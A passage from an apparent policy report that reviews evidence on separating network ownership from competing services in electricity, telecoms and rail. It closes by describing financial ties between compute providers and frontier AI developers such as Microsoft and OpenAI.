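| Minutes without power per customer each year | 191 to 136 | 125 to 77 | 25 to 22* |
| Interruptions per customer each year | 2.7 to 1.8 | 6.1 to 7.3 | 0.4 to 0.3* |
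| Network operating cost per kilowatt-hour, NZ cents | 2.1 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 1.6 | No data |
| Network companies' margin | Rose to about 62% | 49% to 62% | 45% to 46%* |

Both papers report the same cost figures for New Zealand and a fall in total time without power. But the number of interruptions fell in the first paper and rose in the second. Nillesen and Pollitt don't explain the difference, so the claim that quality improved is less secure than the claim that costs fell.

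Otherwise, the two papers disagree mostly about how to weigh the same facts. The first paper treated a large drop in operating costs as evidence that separation could be worthwhile elsewhere. By the time of the second, New Zealand had let network companies back into generation and, under certain conditions, retail. The second paper also considered disappointing Dutch results and gave more weight to the absence of lower charges for customers. Dansk Energi, the Danish energy companies' association, funded the second paper while Denmark was considering ownership separation for its distribution networks.

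The later paper also reviews 23 earlier papers and reports on distribution. On costs, 16 counted against ownership separation and two in favour. On competition, five counted against and three in favour, and on quality, two against and three in favour. The rest were inconclusive or did not address the question. The count on costs is less decisive than it looks, because many of the 16 estimated the savings of integrated companies, as Gugler and colleagues did for transmission, or forecast the effects of the Dutch plan. The two favourable papers are the published versions of the New Zealand studies by Nillesen and Pollitt and by Filippini and Wetzel, which measured costs before and after a real separation.

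In the United States, by contrast, Kwoka, Pollitt and Sergici (cited by Heim and colleagues) found that distribution companies became less efficient when states forced them to give up generation. Companies that gave it up voluntarily showed no significant loss of efficiency.

### The Dutch forecast and the Dutch result

In 2005, before the Netherlands required ownership separation, its official economic planning bureau, the CPB, tried to forecast the effects. *Vertical separation of the energy-distribution industry*, by Mulder, Shestalova and Lijesen, compared four arrangements. The first was the existing form of legal separation, in which many network companies had almost no staff and did not control their own assets. The second gave network companies control of their assets and a proper set of tasks. The third also protected their finances from the parent company, and the fourth was ownership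 separation.

Mulder and colleagues expected stricter separation to improve network performance and make regulators more effective. They thought the gain from retail competition would probably be small. The largest uncertain cost came from cross-border leases, financing deals with American investors that the companies might have to renegotiate at great expense. They called the net effect of ownership separation ambiguous.

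Later forecasts were also inconclusive. According to Nillesen and Pollitt's 2008 paper, the bureau's work suggested that separation would have no net effect on welfare unless it also helped small local generators or led to privatisation. De Nooij and Baarsma predicted a net loss in every scenario except one they considered unrealistic.

Parliament passed the law in 2006. Nuon and Essent, two of the four large integrated companies, sold their generation and retail businesses in 2009. Nillesen and Pollitt found no significant change in retail competition, outages or network margins in the years to 2017.

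This is weaker evidence of failure than it appears. Eneco, another of the four, fought the law in court and did not separate until 2017, so for most of the "after" period the country had both separated and integrated companies. The Dutch networks also had little room to become more reliable, since the average customer already lost power for only 25 minutes a year.

### Legal separation in German distribution

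Germany offers a better test because only some companies had to separate. Heim and colleagues compared how grid charges changed between 2005 and 2014 at companies that legally separated their networks and at companies that remained integrated. Separation lowered charges by about 5% while the regulator let companies recover whatever costs they had. From 2009 the regulator set revenue caps that rewarded efficiency, and the reduction grew to about 9%.

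The companies that had to separate were much larger than the rest, and their charges might have changed differently even without separation. But the result held when the researchers left out companies that had separated voluntarily, and it passed placebo tests, which check for an effect where there shouldn't be one. An earlier study by Nikogosian and Veith found no significant effect from compulsory separation, but it used data from a single month, so it could not track how companies changed over time.

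A parent company could still help its retail business even after grid charges fell. In Britain, seven of the 14 regional electricity companies had split their networks from their retail businesses. Davies and Waddams Price, whose work Nillesen and Pollitt summarise, found that retailers still tied to a network lost customers more slowly, and that their local market share in any given year was on average more than 8% higher. The companies chose whether to split, so this may partly reflect other differences between them.

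The British regulator had to intervene under legal separation too. In 2000 it moved a significant share of costs from distribution companies' accounts to their retail businesses' accounts, because the existing allocation of costs made it harder for outside retailers to compete.

### The price of going beyond legal separation

Nillesen and Pollitt give the clearest figures for the cost of ownership separation in distribution. In their later paper, they put the one-off cost at €130 per customer in New Zealand and €70 in the Netherlands. The New Zealand figure comes from three companies with about half the market, and much of it is losses on electricity contracts the companies had to sell. The buyers may have gained what the sellers lost, so the cost to the country was probably lower.

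The Dutch companies also had to pay more to borrow. Nillesen and Pollitt estimate an extra 0.15 percentage points of interest on €11 billion of loans, or about €2 a year for each of eight million customers. At least part of this extra cost appears to be real, although Lapuerta had argued in advance that this kind of cost is an illusion. He reasoned that if a retail business has to pay more to borrow once it is on its own, the network must have been subsidising it, so the network's credit rating should improve after the split. But none of the three Dutch network companies for which Nillesen and Pollitt give ratings got a better one than its integrated parent had, and one got a worse one.

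These sums are modest if separation makes a network cheaper to run. The 2008 paper put New Zealand's one-off cost at NZ$237 per customer in the prices of the time. A 17% saving on 2.1 cents is about 0.36 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a hypothetical customer who uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, that would repay the cost in under seven years. But customers would benefit only if a regulator made the networks pass the saving on, which New Zealand's did not do. The Dutch figures show no significant saving to offset the cost.

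No study cited here measures the same step for transmission. Gugler and colleagues estimated the cost of giving up integration altogether at 14%, but a company may incur much of that cost under legal separation. Mulder and colleagues judged that, in Dutch distribution, most of the operating savings from integration would disappear once a network company had its own staff and tasks, and that a change of owner would add little to the loss.

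The case for ownership separation is still stronger in transmission than in distribution. A transmission owner that favours its own power stations can hold back competition across a whole wholesale market, as one did in Chile. Transmission also has fewer companies to reorganise. Germany has four transmission operators and about 880 distributors. In distribution, legal separation and price regulation lowered charges for German customers, while ownership separation in New Zealand and the Netherlands brought no lasting gain in retail competition.

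## What did separation achieve in telecoms?

A telephone company in the 1970s was much like an integrated electricity utility. It owned the local network (the wires from each home to the nearest exchange) and also sold things that depended on those wires, such as long-distance calls and telephones. Competitors in those businesses had to connect to its network. But technology changed much faster in telecoms than in electricity, and cable, mobile and fibre networks eventually gave many customers an alternative to the old wires.

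The United States, Britain and New Zealand have between them tried conduct rules, functional separation, legal separation and separate ownership, sometimes applying more than one to the same company.

### The break-up of AT&T

The Department of Justice sued AT&T in 1974. AT&T's Bell System was then the largest private employer in the United States, with a million staff. It provided about 85% of both local and long-distance service, and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, had 82% of the market for telephone equipment. According to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022), the department alleged that Bell would not connect competing long-distance companies to its local networks, that it would not connect other manufacturers' equipment, and that its local companies bought most of their equipment from Western Electric.

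Regulators held down local rates, which may have given Bell a reason to take its monopoly profit in long distance and equipment instead, as in the earlier example of a capped input price. William Baxter, the official who ran the case, was convinced that regulation gave Bell this motive. Watzinger and Schnitzer call the point debatable, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was supposed to prevent such conduct. The FCC had been trying for decades.

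AT&T settled in 1982, and the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, its research arm, Bell Laboratories, and Western Electric. The local companies became seven independent regional firms, the "Baby Bells", which had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks. Households could now choose a long-distance company in advance and reach it by dialling 1, whereas customers of AT&T's rivals had previously needed to dial a long access code.

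Competitors quickly gained market share. Western Electric supplied 92% of the local companies' equipment in 1982 but only 58% in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. AT&T's share of long distance fell to about half by the mid-1990s.

Long-distance prices fell too, but they are a poor measure of what the break-up achieved. *Telecommunications Liberalization* explains that telephone companies had generally kept local charges low and long-distance rates artificially high. During the 1980s the FCC moved some of the cost of the local network onto a fixed monthly charge, so higher local bills offset part of what customers saved on long-distance calls.

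Many people feared that the breakup would hurt innovation, because Bell Laboratories had produced the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patent categories in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with closely related categories in which it had received fewer. The two groups followed similar trends until 1982. After that, patents by American inventors in Bell's categories rose by 19% relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. Companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase, and more than a third of it came from firms that had never patented before.

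Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than a weighted combination of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's earlier record. That shortfall equals 24% of Bell's yearly average from 1970 to 1981. But the successors filed about 16 more highly cited patents a year than expected from a similar comparison, a large gain on the earlier average of 42.5. The 24% figure may overstate Bell's decline, because the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced AT&T's break-up, which could have made IBM more willing to invest.

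The 19% gain followed a package of changes that included new owners, equal access and a ban on manufacturing by the Baby Bells. We therefore can't tell what equal access alone would have achieved, although conduct rules had already been in place for decades before the gain. Watzinger and Schnitzer's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023) still warns that a break-up can be enormously costly and makes sense only if no cheaper measure would bring the same benefits.

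### The bans on lines of business

The settlement barred the Baby Bells from long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and "information services" such as electronic databases. Equal access rules governed how they treated other companies, and the bans removed a reason to discriminate, because a Baby Bell with no long-distance business gained nothing by degrading another carrier's calls. But the bans also kept seven large companies that might have been strong competitors out of those markets.

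A Baby Bell could ask the court to lift a ban, but it had to show that there was no substantial possibility that it would use its local monopoly to impede competition in the market it wanted to enter. Harold Greene, the judge who oversaw the settlement, therefore spent 12 years regulating the industry part-time. He allowed voice mail in 1988 and lifted the rest of the information-services ban in 1991, after an appeals court told him to apply a more lenient test.

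Congress replaced the settlement in 1996 and used the long-distance ban to push the Baby Bells to open their local networks to competitors. Each company could sell long-distance service in its own region, one state at a time, once it had met a 14-point checklist for opening its network. By the end of 2003 the Baby Bells had permission in every state in their regions. Two years later one of them, SBC, bought AT&T and took its name.

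AT&T split again in 1996, this time by choice. It spun off its equipment business as Lucent, partly because the Baby Bells were about to compete with it in long distance and did not want to buy equipment from a rival.

The 1996 law relied on access rules to bring competition to local service. New companies won a considerable share of the market, but many struggled or failed. *Is Structural Separation of Incumbent Local Exchange Carriers Necessary for Competition?* (Crandall and Sidak, 2001) describes how several states and influential members of Congress then considered making the Baby Bells put their wholesale and retail businesses into separate subsidiaries. No national requirement followed.

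### The Computer Inquiries

The FCC had faced a related problem since the 1960s, when independent firms began selling computing to distant customers over telephone lines. A telephone company that entered this business could make its telephone customers pay some of its computing costs, or give its competitors worse lines. In 1966 the FCC opened the first of three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries.

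The FCC's 1971 rule let the larger telephone companies sell data processing only through a separate subsidiary with its own staff, accounts and computers. AT&T could not sell it at all, because a 1956 antitrust settlement confined it to telecommunications. The rule depended on officials being able to distinguish communication, which delivered a message unchanged, from data processing. But telephone exchanges were becoming computers, and the FCC had to decide case by case how to classify services that did both.

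In 1980 the FCC adopted a new distinction between "basic" and "enhanced" services. Basic service was plain transmission, while enhanced service used a computer to change the customer's information, supply different information, or let the customer interact with stored information. AT&T could now offer enhanced services, but only through a separate subsidiary.

In 1981 the FCC refused to let AT&T store voice messages in its own exchanges, because storage made the service an "enhanced" one. AT&T would have had to offer it through a subsidiary, with separate equipment connected to the exchange. Voice mail from telephone companies did not become common until late in the decade. But AT&T had earlier suppressed a similar product on its own initiative. Watzinger and Schnitzer recount that an engineer at Bell Laboratories developed an answering machine in 1934, and that AT&T kept it secret for fear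 that people would phone less if someone might record them.

In its third inquiry, in 1986, the FCC replaced the requirement for separate subsidiaries with conduct rules. Telephone companies could now offer enhanced services themselves if they sold competitors the same connections on the same terms, gave notice of network changes, and kept their costs separate in their accounts. The FCC had concluded that separation duplicated staff and equipment and discouraged services that worked best inside the network. It also thought that accounting and access rules could control discrimination at lower cost.

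An appeals court found the FCC's reasoning inadequate in 1990 and again in 1994. The second time, the FCC had retreated from a plan to make telephone companies offer the components of their networks separately, but had not explained why competitors would still be safe without it. The companies continued to operate under interim arrangements, and in 2005 the FCC exempted their broadband services from most of these rules.

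The harm done by the subsidiary rule is hard to measure, because nobody can count the services that companies never launched. Entry by independent firms is easier to see. In the 1990s, thousands of them sold dial-up internet access over ordinary telephone lines. Most entered the market after conduct rules had replaced the subsidiary rule, so the duty to sell lines to everyone probably contributed more to their entry than structural separation did.

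### Why the legal boundary kept moving

The FCC defined its boundary by what a service did, but new technology kept changing which functions made sense to combine. Once an exchange could store a message as cheaply as it could route one, requiring a separate company to handle storage added cost without making the local network easier for rivals to use. Each new product could also start a dispute over its classification, which competitors had a strong incentive to prolong.

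A boundary drawn around a physical asset should last longer, because wires and ducts change more slowly than services. Britain and New Zealand later drew boundaries of this kind, but even these needed adjustment. When BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, began running fibre to street cabinets, the cabinets needed electronics that its separation rules had not provided for, and the regulator amended the rules in 2009. A ban on AI developers selling applications would need a boundary based on function, like the American one, because function is what distinguishes a model from a product.

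### Functional separation in Britain and New Zealand

In the mid-2000s, BT's competitors complained that it was slow to give them access to its local lines and favoured its own retail business. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, could have referred the case to the competition authorities, which had the power to break BT up. BT avoided a referral in 2005 by giving legally binding undertakings. It put the local network into a new division, Openreach, with its own managers and bonuses. BT's retail arm had to buy the main network products at the same prices, within the same timescales and through the same ordering systems as its competitors.

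New Zealand had a similar problem with Telecom, which the government privatised as an integrated company in 1990. In 2006 the government decided to open Telecom's local lines to competitors. Operational separation, a form of functional separation, followed in 2008. FiberCop's *New Zealand's Structural separation* describes an oversight group that Telecom set up to investigate breaches and report them to its own board and to the regulator, the Commerce Commission.

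Competitors had taken over fewer than a quarter of a million of BT's lines at the end of 2005 and more than five million three years later. But Ofcom had also pushed down the price of using those lines, so the growth wasn't all due to separation. *Did Separating Openreach from British Telecom Benefit Consumers?* accepts that prices fell, but finds that investment and customer satisfaction fell too. It describes a trade-off in which customers got cheaper broadband at first but then waited longer than people in comparable countries for better networks.

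*Vertical Separation of Telecommunications Networks*, by Crandall, Eisenach and Litan, examined Australia, Italy, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which had all introduced some form of separation since 2002. It found no sign that separation had speeded up the spread of broadband or increased investment. According to Oxera's *Vertical separation* (2018), France, Spain and the Netherlands considered separation in telecoms but did not adopt it.

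Supporters of Ofcom's approach had argued that it increased competition without harming investment. TELUS, a Canadian telephone company with its own network to protect, filed a report with its regulator disputing this. The sceptics' evidence has weaknesses too. In most of the five countries, separation was only two or three years old when Crandall, Eisenach and Litan wrote, less time than it takes to plan and build a new network. The period also included the financial crisis. Governments tend to separate companies whose performance has already disappointed them, so poor performance afterwards may have causes that predate separation.

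Telecoms investment in New Zealand did not collapse under operational separation. The Commerce Commission's *2011 Annual Telecommunications Monitoring Report* (2012) shows total investment rising from NZ$0.92 billion in 2005/06 to a peak of NZ$1.69 billion in 2008/09, then falling to NZ$1.24 billion in 2010/11. Telecom invested NZ$1.21 billion of the peak amount. Some of that went on street cabinets it had promised to build or upgrade, but some went on the separation itself, which did not improve the network for customers. The evidence for functional separation is therefore reasonable on entry and prices, but weak on investment.

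### New Zealand's full split

Telecom went further in 2011 and split into two listed companies. Chorus took the network, and Telecom, later renamed Spark, kept the retail business. Shareholders received one Chorus share for every five Telecom shares. A government plan to bring fibre to 75% of New Zealanders, with NZ$1.5 billion of public money, prompted the split. Burrell's *Telecom split nearly didn't happen* explains that the plan barred its network partners from selling retail services.

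Telecom could have stayed whole and competed with a state-funded network, but according to the NZ Herald, the company said this would be destructive for both sides. Its chief executive also called escape from the burden of regulation a "big benefit". Telecom split voluntarily, but only because the alternative looked worse. Converge Digest reported that Chorus became the government's partner in 24 of 33 regions, and IT Brief New Zealand put the public investment in its network at up to NZ$929 million.

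The telecoms commissioner, Ross Patterson, told Parliament three months later that the split was a "game changer" and that neither company now had an economic incentive to squeeze out rivals (McBeth, *NZ regulator happy with outcome of Telecom split*). He was judging their incentives, since three months was too short to show results. Vodafone later credited the split with stronger retail competition, more investment and simpler regulation. But it depended on other companies' networks for much of its broadband business, so it had an interest in separation elsewhere. The fibre subsidy also makes it impossible to say how much of the new investment came from the change of ownership.

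The oversight group closed in 2011 because there was no longer a parent company to watch. Separating ownership ended the argument about favouritism, but not the one about price. Chorus was still a monopoly in most places, and the Commerce Commission soon moved to cut the prices Chorus charged for its old copper lines. Lower copper prices threatened both Chorus's income and demand for the fibre that the government was helping to pay for. The New Zealand Initiative's *The plight of Chorus and its shareholders* blames the government, which had become an investor in the industry while also being responsible for regulating it impartially.

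### Legal separation in Britain and its supervision

Britain kept Openreach inside the BT group. In 2016, after a decade of functional separation, Ofcom concluded that Openreach still had an incentive to make decisions in BT's interests and did not consult competitors enough about investment plans that affected them. It also thought BT had invested too little in the network, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Publishes 2025 UK Report on Openreach's Independence* (2025). BT agreed in 2017 to make Openreach a separate company with its own board, staff and strategy. The staff transferred in 2018, although BT kept ownership of the network's physical assets.

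Supervising this arrangement takes a lot of work. BT and Openreach each have a compliance office that records breaches and a board committee that reviews them. A permanent Ofcom team, the Openreach Monitoring Unit, checks both companies and publishes an annual report. Ofcom's *The Openreach Monitoring Unit* explains that the unit does not resolve individual complaints, which go through a separate disputes process. Staff also need regular retraining, because people who move between the two companies can carry information or loyalties across.

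The September 2025 report found that the arrangements were working well. Ofcom recorded few breaches that year and opened no new formal investigations, according to its *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017, since updated). Competitors did not object to the system as a whole, but some worried about how Openreach was closing old exchanges and choosing where to build fibre. BT's compliance review for 2024–25 mentions work to clarify how its personnel processes balance Openreach's independence against opportunities for growth and succession across the group. Common ownership makes this balance hard to settle, because an Openreach manager who hopes for a later job at BT has some reason to please BT.

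Much of this evidence comes from the companies' own reporting and shows whether they followed the rules. Results for customers are harder to attribute to separation. Ofcom's five-yearly review, *Promoting competition and investment in fibre networks* (2026), shows that full-fibre coverage rose from 24% of premises in May 2021 to 77% in July 2025. Over about the same period, the share of premises with a choice of networks rose from 30% to 74%. By November 2026, Openreach alone had reached 24.1 million premises (Jackson, 2026, *BT Group see UK FTTP coverage top 24.1 million premises*). These gains counter the earlier complaint that separation had left Britain behind on fibre, but they don't prove that legal separation produced them. Ofcom had also made Openreach share its ducts and poles, which made it cheaper for other companies to build networks and gave Openreach a reason to build before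 they did.

Ofcom still considers BT dominant in most of the markets it reviewed, and has kept non-discrimination rules, separate accounts and price controls for 2026 to 2031. BUUK, a competing network company, asked for a complete split between BT and its network business, Openreach, or, as a milder alternative, a rule that BT's retail business must invite bids from networks instead of automatically using Openreach. Ofcom replied that further separation was outside the scope of the review. But it listed Openreach's link with a large retailer among the likely reasons its fibre has higher take-up than that of many newer networks. This resembles the old complaint that Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric, Bell's own manufacturer. Requiring Openreach to treat retailers equally does not address the problem, because the business being favoured is Openreach itself.

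In September 2026 Ofcom blocked an Openreach discount worth £35 on connection and £9.50 a month afterwards. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom set precedent by banning price cut on Openreach's UK broadband lines*, reports that the regulator thought newer networks might be unable to match the discount and still cover their costs. Openreach replied that regulation should not protect poor business models. Selling Openreach would not have settled this dispute, because an independent Openreach would have just as much reason to undercut its competitors.

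## What did separation achieve in rail?

Railway track, like an electricity grid, is usually a monopoly, but several companies can compete to run trains on it. Since 1991 the European Union has gradually opened its railways to competition and required the old state railways to separate track from trains, at least into divisions with their own accounts.

*Comparing the Costs of Vertical Separation, Integration, and Intermediate Organisational Structures* (Mizutani, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes how far different countries separated track from trains. Sweden and Britain split them between unconnected organisations. Germany put them in separate subsidiaries of one holding company, which is the railway version of legal separation. France moved a few functions, such as allocating track space and setting charges, to a separate body. Japan and most other countries outside Europe kept their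 railways integrated.

### Why track and trains are hard to separate

If a power station fails, the grid operator can replace its output with power from another station. Trains are less interchangeable. A late train holds up the trains behind it on the same track, and its carriages and crew may be needed for the next service elsewhere.

Worn wheels damage rails, and rough rails damage wheels. Under separation, a train company that skimps on wheel maintenance saves money while the track owner pays for part of the damage. An integrated railway pays for both wheel maintenance and track repairs, so it has a reason to keep the total cost low.

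Van de Velde, Nash and colleagues (2012), in *EVES-Rail*, sort these problems by how far ahead the companies have to plan. Investments in track and trains last for decades and have to match, since electric wires are useless without electric trains. Service and staffing plans come next. Each year's timetable must then fit passenger trains, freight trains and gaps for repairs onto the same line. When something breaks, controllers have to improvise. At every stage, one company may bear a cost while the other gets the benefit. Track charges and delay penalties correct some of this mismatch, but van de Velde and colleagues doubt that such payments can correct all of it.

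### Railtrack and the Hatfield derailment

Britain began breaking up British Rail, its national operator, in April 1994 and replaced it with about 100 organisations. One of them, Railtrack, owned the track and signals, while other companies ran the trains. The government sold Railtrack to private investors in 1996. Railtrack hired contractors to maintain the rails and had to compensate train companies for delays it caused.

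On 17 October 2000 a rail broke under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Managers had known for months that the rail was faulty. "Who on earth would want to run the trains after this?", an article in *The Independent*, argued that they were reluctant to close the line because Railtrack would have had to pay compensation. A penalty designed to make the track owner avoid delays may therefore have discouraged an urgent repair.

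The official investigation found that Balfour Beatty, the maintenance contractor, had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. The main failure it identified was therefore between the track owner and its contractor. A country could separate track from trains without contracting out maintenance.

Railtrack didn't know how many other rails had similar cracks, so it imposed speed limits across the country. The repairs and compensation strained its finances, which the overrunning upgrade of the line from London to Glasgow had already weakened. The government put Railtrack into administration in October 2001. A year later, Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track. It soon brought maintenance in-house, but other companies continued to run the trains.

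### The return to one organisation

The government now plans to reunite track and trains in a public body called Great British Railways (GBR). In *Rail reform and Great British Railways*, a minister blames the present system's "poorly coordinated organisations". According to The Railway Magazine (2026), the government thinks fragmented decisions about network access have caused disagreements, late timetables and trouble coping with limited capacity.

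The bill to create GBR entered the House of Commons in November 2025 and the House of Lords in June 2026, according to the Department for Transport's *Railways Bill* page. The government expects GBR to start operating about 12 months after the bill becomes law, so the merger can't take effect before mid-2027. Meanwhile, the state has been taking over the passenger companies, and more than half were in public ownership by February 2026, according to Railway Pro's *Profound changes through the UK Railways Act*. In October the transport secretary set out how GBR would plan trains and infrastructure (Alexander, 2026, *Great British Railways rolling stock and infrastructure strategy*).

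GBR will bring back the problem that separation was meant to solve. It will run passenger trains and also decide who else may use the track, so freight companies and independent passenger operators will depend on an organisation that needs the track for its own trains. Its results will also be hard to interpret, because Britain is changing the railway's ownership and structure at the same time.

### Did separation make the railway less safe?

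After Hatfield, many people blamed the break-up for a series of fatal crashes. At Southall in 1997, a passenger train with a defective warning system passed a red signal and hit a freight train. *Rail Privatisation* (2015), a timeline by the campaign group Bring Back British Rail, lists seven dead and 139 injured. The Independent attributed the defect to a botched reorganisation of the maintenance depot after privatisation.

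There are good reasons to expect such failures. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), prepared by the statistician Andrew Evans, warns that separation can leave safety responsibilities unclear and let important information get lost between organisations. New companies may also lack experience.

A few bad accidents can't show whether the railway as a whole became more dangerous. *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (Evans, 2007) used accident records from 1967 to 2003. Accidents per train-kilometre had been falling under British Rail, and the paper compared the number of accidents after 1993 with the number expected if that trend had continued. Between 1994 and 2003 there were nine fatal collisions, derailments and overruns, compared with 10.8 expected. There were 209 fatal accidents of other kinds, mostly people struck by trains, compared with 319 expected.

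The number of deaths in train crashes was higher than expected because one collision, at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, killed 31 people. Evans still found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe. BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) reports his estimate that about 150 people had probably survived who would have died on the earlier trend. It also quotes the rail analyst Christian Wolmar, who said that the sell-off had contributed to crashes. An organisational change can cause a particular accident even while the total falls.

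Evans's evidence is much stronger for accidents to individuals than for crashes. Fatal crashes are so rare that the difference between nine and 10.8 has a margin of error of about ten either way, which could hide a real deterioration. His later figures are more reassuring. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) reports that 2019 was the twelfth calendar year in a row without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun. That run ended in August 2020, when a derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland killed three people.

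Separate organisations ran the track and the trains throughout those 12 years. The safety record can't be credited to separation, since by 2003 the railway had installed equipment that automatically brakes trains approaching a red signal too fast. But the record is hard to reconcile with the claim that a separated railway must be dangerous.

Japan, by contrast, privatised its railway in 1987 but left the track with the passenger companies. Evans found that over the next two decades, train accidents there were about a quarter below the earlier trend. Both countries, one with separation and one without, therefore did at least as well as their past trends suggested. The OECD report found few other studies, and none of the available results showed that restructuring had harmed safety.

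### Competition under different structures

The European Commission argued for separation mainly as a way to give new train companies fair access to the track. In 2013 it said full separation was the best way to guarantee equal terms. Potential entrants doubted that a holding company would treat them fairly. Some governments objected to full separation, and the Commission did not require it.

Van de Velde and colleagues found that many new companies had entered the market under every structure. Having an independent regulator with the resources to enforce its decisions mattered more. Up to 2010, passenger competition was concentrated in Britain and Sweden, which had separated fully, and Germany, which had a holding company. High-speed competitors have since established themselves in Italy, where the state railway group owns the track, and in Spain, where a separate public body does.

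Van de Velde and colleagues still found some support for separation. Where countries combined it with opening the market, rail won a larger share of passenger travel than under full integration. But they found no such advantage over the holding company model, and no evidence that separation brought more competition than that model.

The Community of European Railway and Infrastructure Companies (CER), which commissioned this study, is a trade association whose members included railways that the Commission's preferred policy would have split up. Entry is also an incomplete test of fair access, because a company can win a contract and still get worse time slots on the track than the owner's trains. There is therefore good evidence that competition can develop without full separation, but weaker evidence that a holding company treats all train operators equally.

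### How costs depend on traffic

Earlier studies disagreed about how separation affected costs, sometimes in the same country. One found that Swedish operating costs fell by about 10% after separation, which came with competitive bidding for contracts, while another concluded that separation had raised costs there. Mizutani and Uranishi (2013), in *Does vertical separation reduce cost?*, proposed that the effect depended on how busy the railway was.

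On a quiet line, engineers can repair the track between trains, and a simple contract may be enough to arrange it. On a busy line, almost every repair displaces a train. The companies then need more meetings and more detailed contracts, and have more to argue about when work overruns.

To test this, Mizutani and Uranishi estimated a cost equation, as Gugler and colleagues did for electricity, and let the effect of separation vary with traffic. For a separated railway, they added together the costs of the track and train companies. Two later studies extended the method to the holding company model. The newest is *The cost effects of investment coordination under alternative vertical structures* (Smith, Sun and Mizutani, 2026). The last column of the table gives the traffic level above which full separation costs more than full integration. Traffic in these samples averaged a little over 60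 trains a day on each stretch of line.

| Study | Sample | Britain included? | Break-even traffic, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizutani and Uranishi, 2013 | 30 railways, 1994–2007 | No | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| Mizutani and colleagues, 2014 | 33 railways, 1994–2010 | Yes | 0.99 times |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | 33 railways, 1994–2017 | Yes | 1.33 times |

Separation has large effects on costs away from the break-even point. The 2014 equation implies that it raises costs by about 30% on a railway twice as busy as the average and lowers them by about 23% on a railway half as busy as the average. The 2026 equation implies a rise of 14% and a fall of 27%. Mizutani and colleagues suggest that quiet railways gain because separation makes costs and subsidies easier to see.

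All three studies find that separation becomes more expensive as traffic grows, but they come from overlapping groups of researchers and build on the same data. Britain, Sweden and Japan each kept one structure throughout the years studied, so the results depend heavily on comparisons between countries that differ in other ways. Most of the busiest railways in the first sample were Japanese or Swiss, and all of those were integrated. However, Mizutani and colleagues got very similar results when they left out Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

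The break-even point is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Mizutani and colleagues estimated that imposing full separation on the rest of the EU would cost €5.8 billion a year, rising to €14.5 billion if traffic grew by half. CER partly funded this research too, and its members checked and amended some of the data. *EVES-Rail* used the €5.8 billion figure to argue against the Commission's policy.

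The newer equation reverses the result for some of these countries. Germany averaged 73 trains a day in 2007 and Belgium 77, according to the 2011 version of Mizutani and Uranishi's paper. Both were above the 2014 break-even point of 63, but in the 2026 study a holding company becomes cheaper than full separation only above 80 trains a day, if investment is average. On that estimate, separating the German and Belgian railways would have slightly reduced their costs, and much of the €5.8 billion would disappear.

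Smith and colleagues also tested whether separated companies coordinate investment badly. Van de Velde and colleagues had expected heavy investment to make separation more expensive, but on separated railways, 10% more investment for the same traffic went with total costs about 1% lower. There was no clear effect under the other structures. New signals may prevent the breakdowns that separate companies handle poorly, or regulators may examine a stand-alone track company's plans more closely, but the study couldn't tell which explanation was right.

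### Coordination and the cost of separation

These results suggest that separation raises costs more when two activities must be tightly coordinated. A single estimate of the savings from integration, like the 14% for electricity generation and transmission, can hide large differences between companies in the same industry.

The cost of separation also depends on the kind of coordination the companies need. Merkert and colleagues, whom Mizutani and colleagues cite, put transaction costs, such as negotiating and enforcing contracts, at only 2% to 3% of railway costs. Poor decisions can cost more if each company acts in its own financial interest. Track and train companies can negotiate a major investment over several years, with a regulator checking the plans. But they have only minutes to decide which train should wait after a signal fails, and no contract can cover every such case. By the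 same reasoning, it should cost less to separate a cloud business that rents out standard chips than one that designs its chips jointly with the models that will run on them.

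## How are compute providers tied to frontier developers, and has anyone been harmed?

Governments separated grids and railway tracks because rivals had no other network to use. A frontier developer can rent computing power from several large suppliers, but most of these suppliers also train competing models, own a stake in a customer, or both.

Google has the closest tie because it owns its chips, its cloud and Gemini. No contract exists between the cloud and Gemini that an outsider could compare with other developers' terms. This is full integration in the discrimination test described earlier. The other ties are shareholdings, loans and contracts. Stock-market filings made many of their terms public in 2026.

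### Microsoft and OpenAI

According to Microsoft's annual regulatory filing, *Form 10-K* (2026), Microsoft holds about 25% of OpenAI, so accounting rules treat OpenAI as a related party and require Microsoft to disclose their dealings. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's own revenue, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion. By then Microsoft had invested $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, about half of what it received in revenue from OpenAI in that year alone.

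Bishop pointed out that the $10 billion OpenAI brought in during the following quarter was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, or from search and advertising. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis that attributed about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

Microsoft and OpenAI have loosened their exclusive arrangements. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider in 2019. An October 2025 agreement, which invest24 reproduces, still let only Microsoft's Azure cloud offer OpenAI's API until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. According to CentrumXP, an April 2026 change allowed OpenAI to work with Amazon's cloud, but OpenAI has also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

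### Anthropic's investors and suppliers

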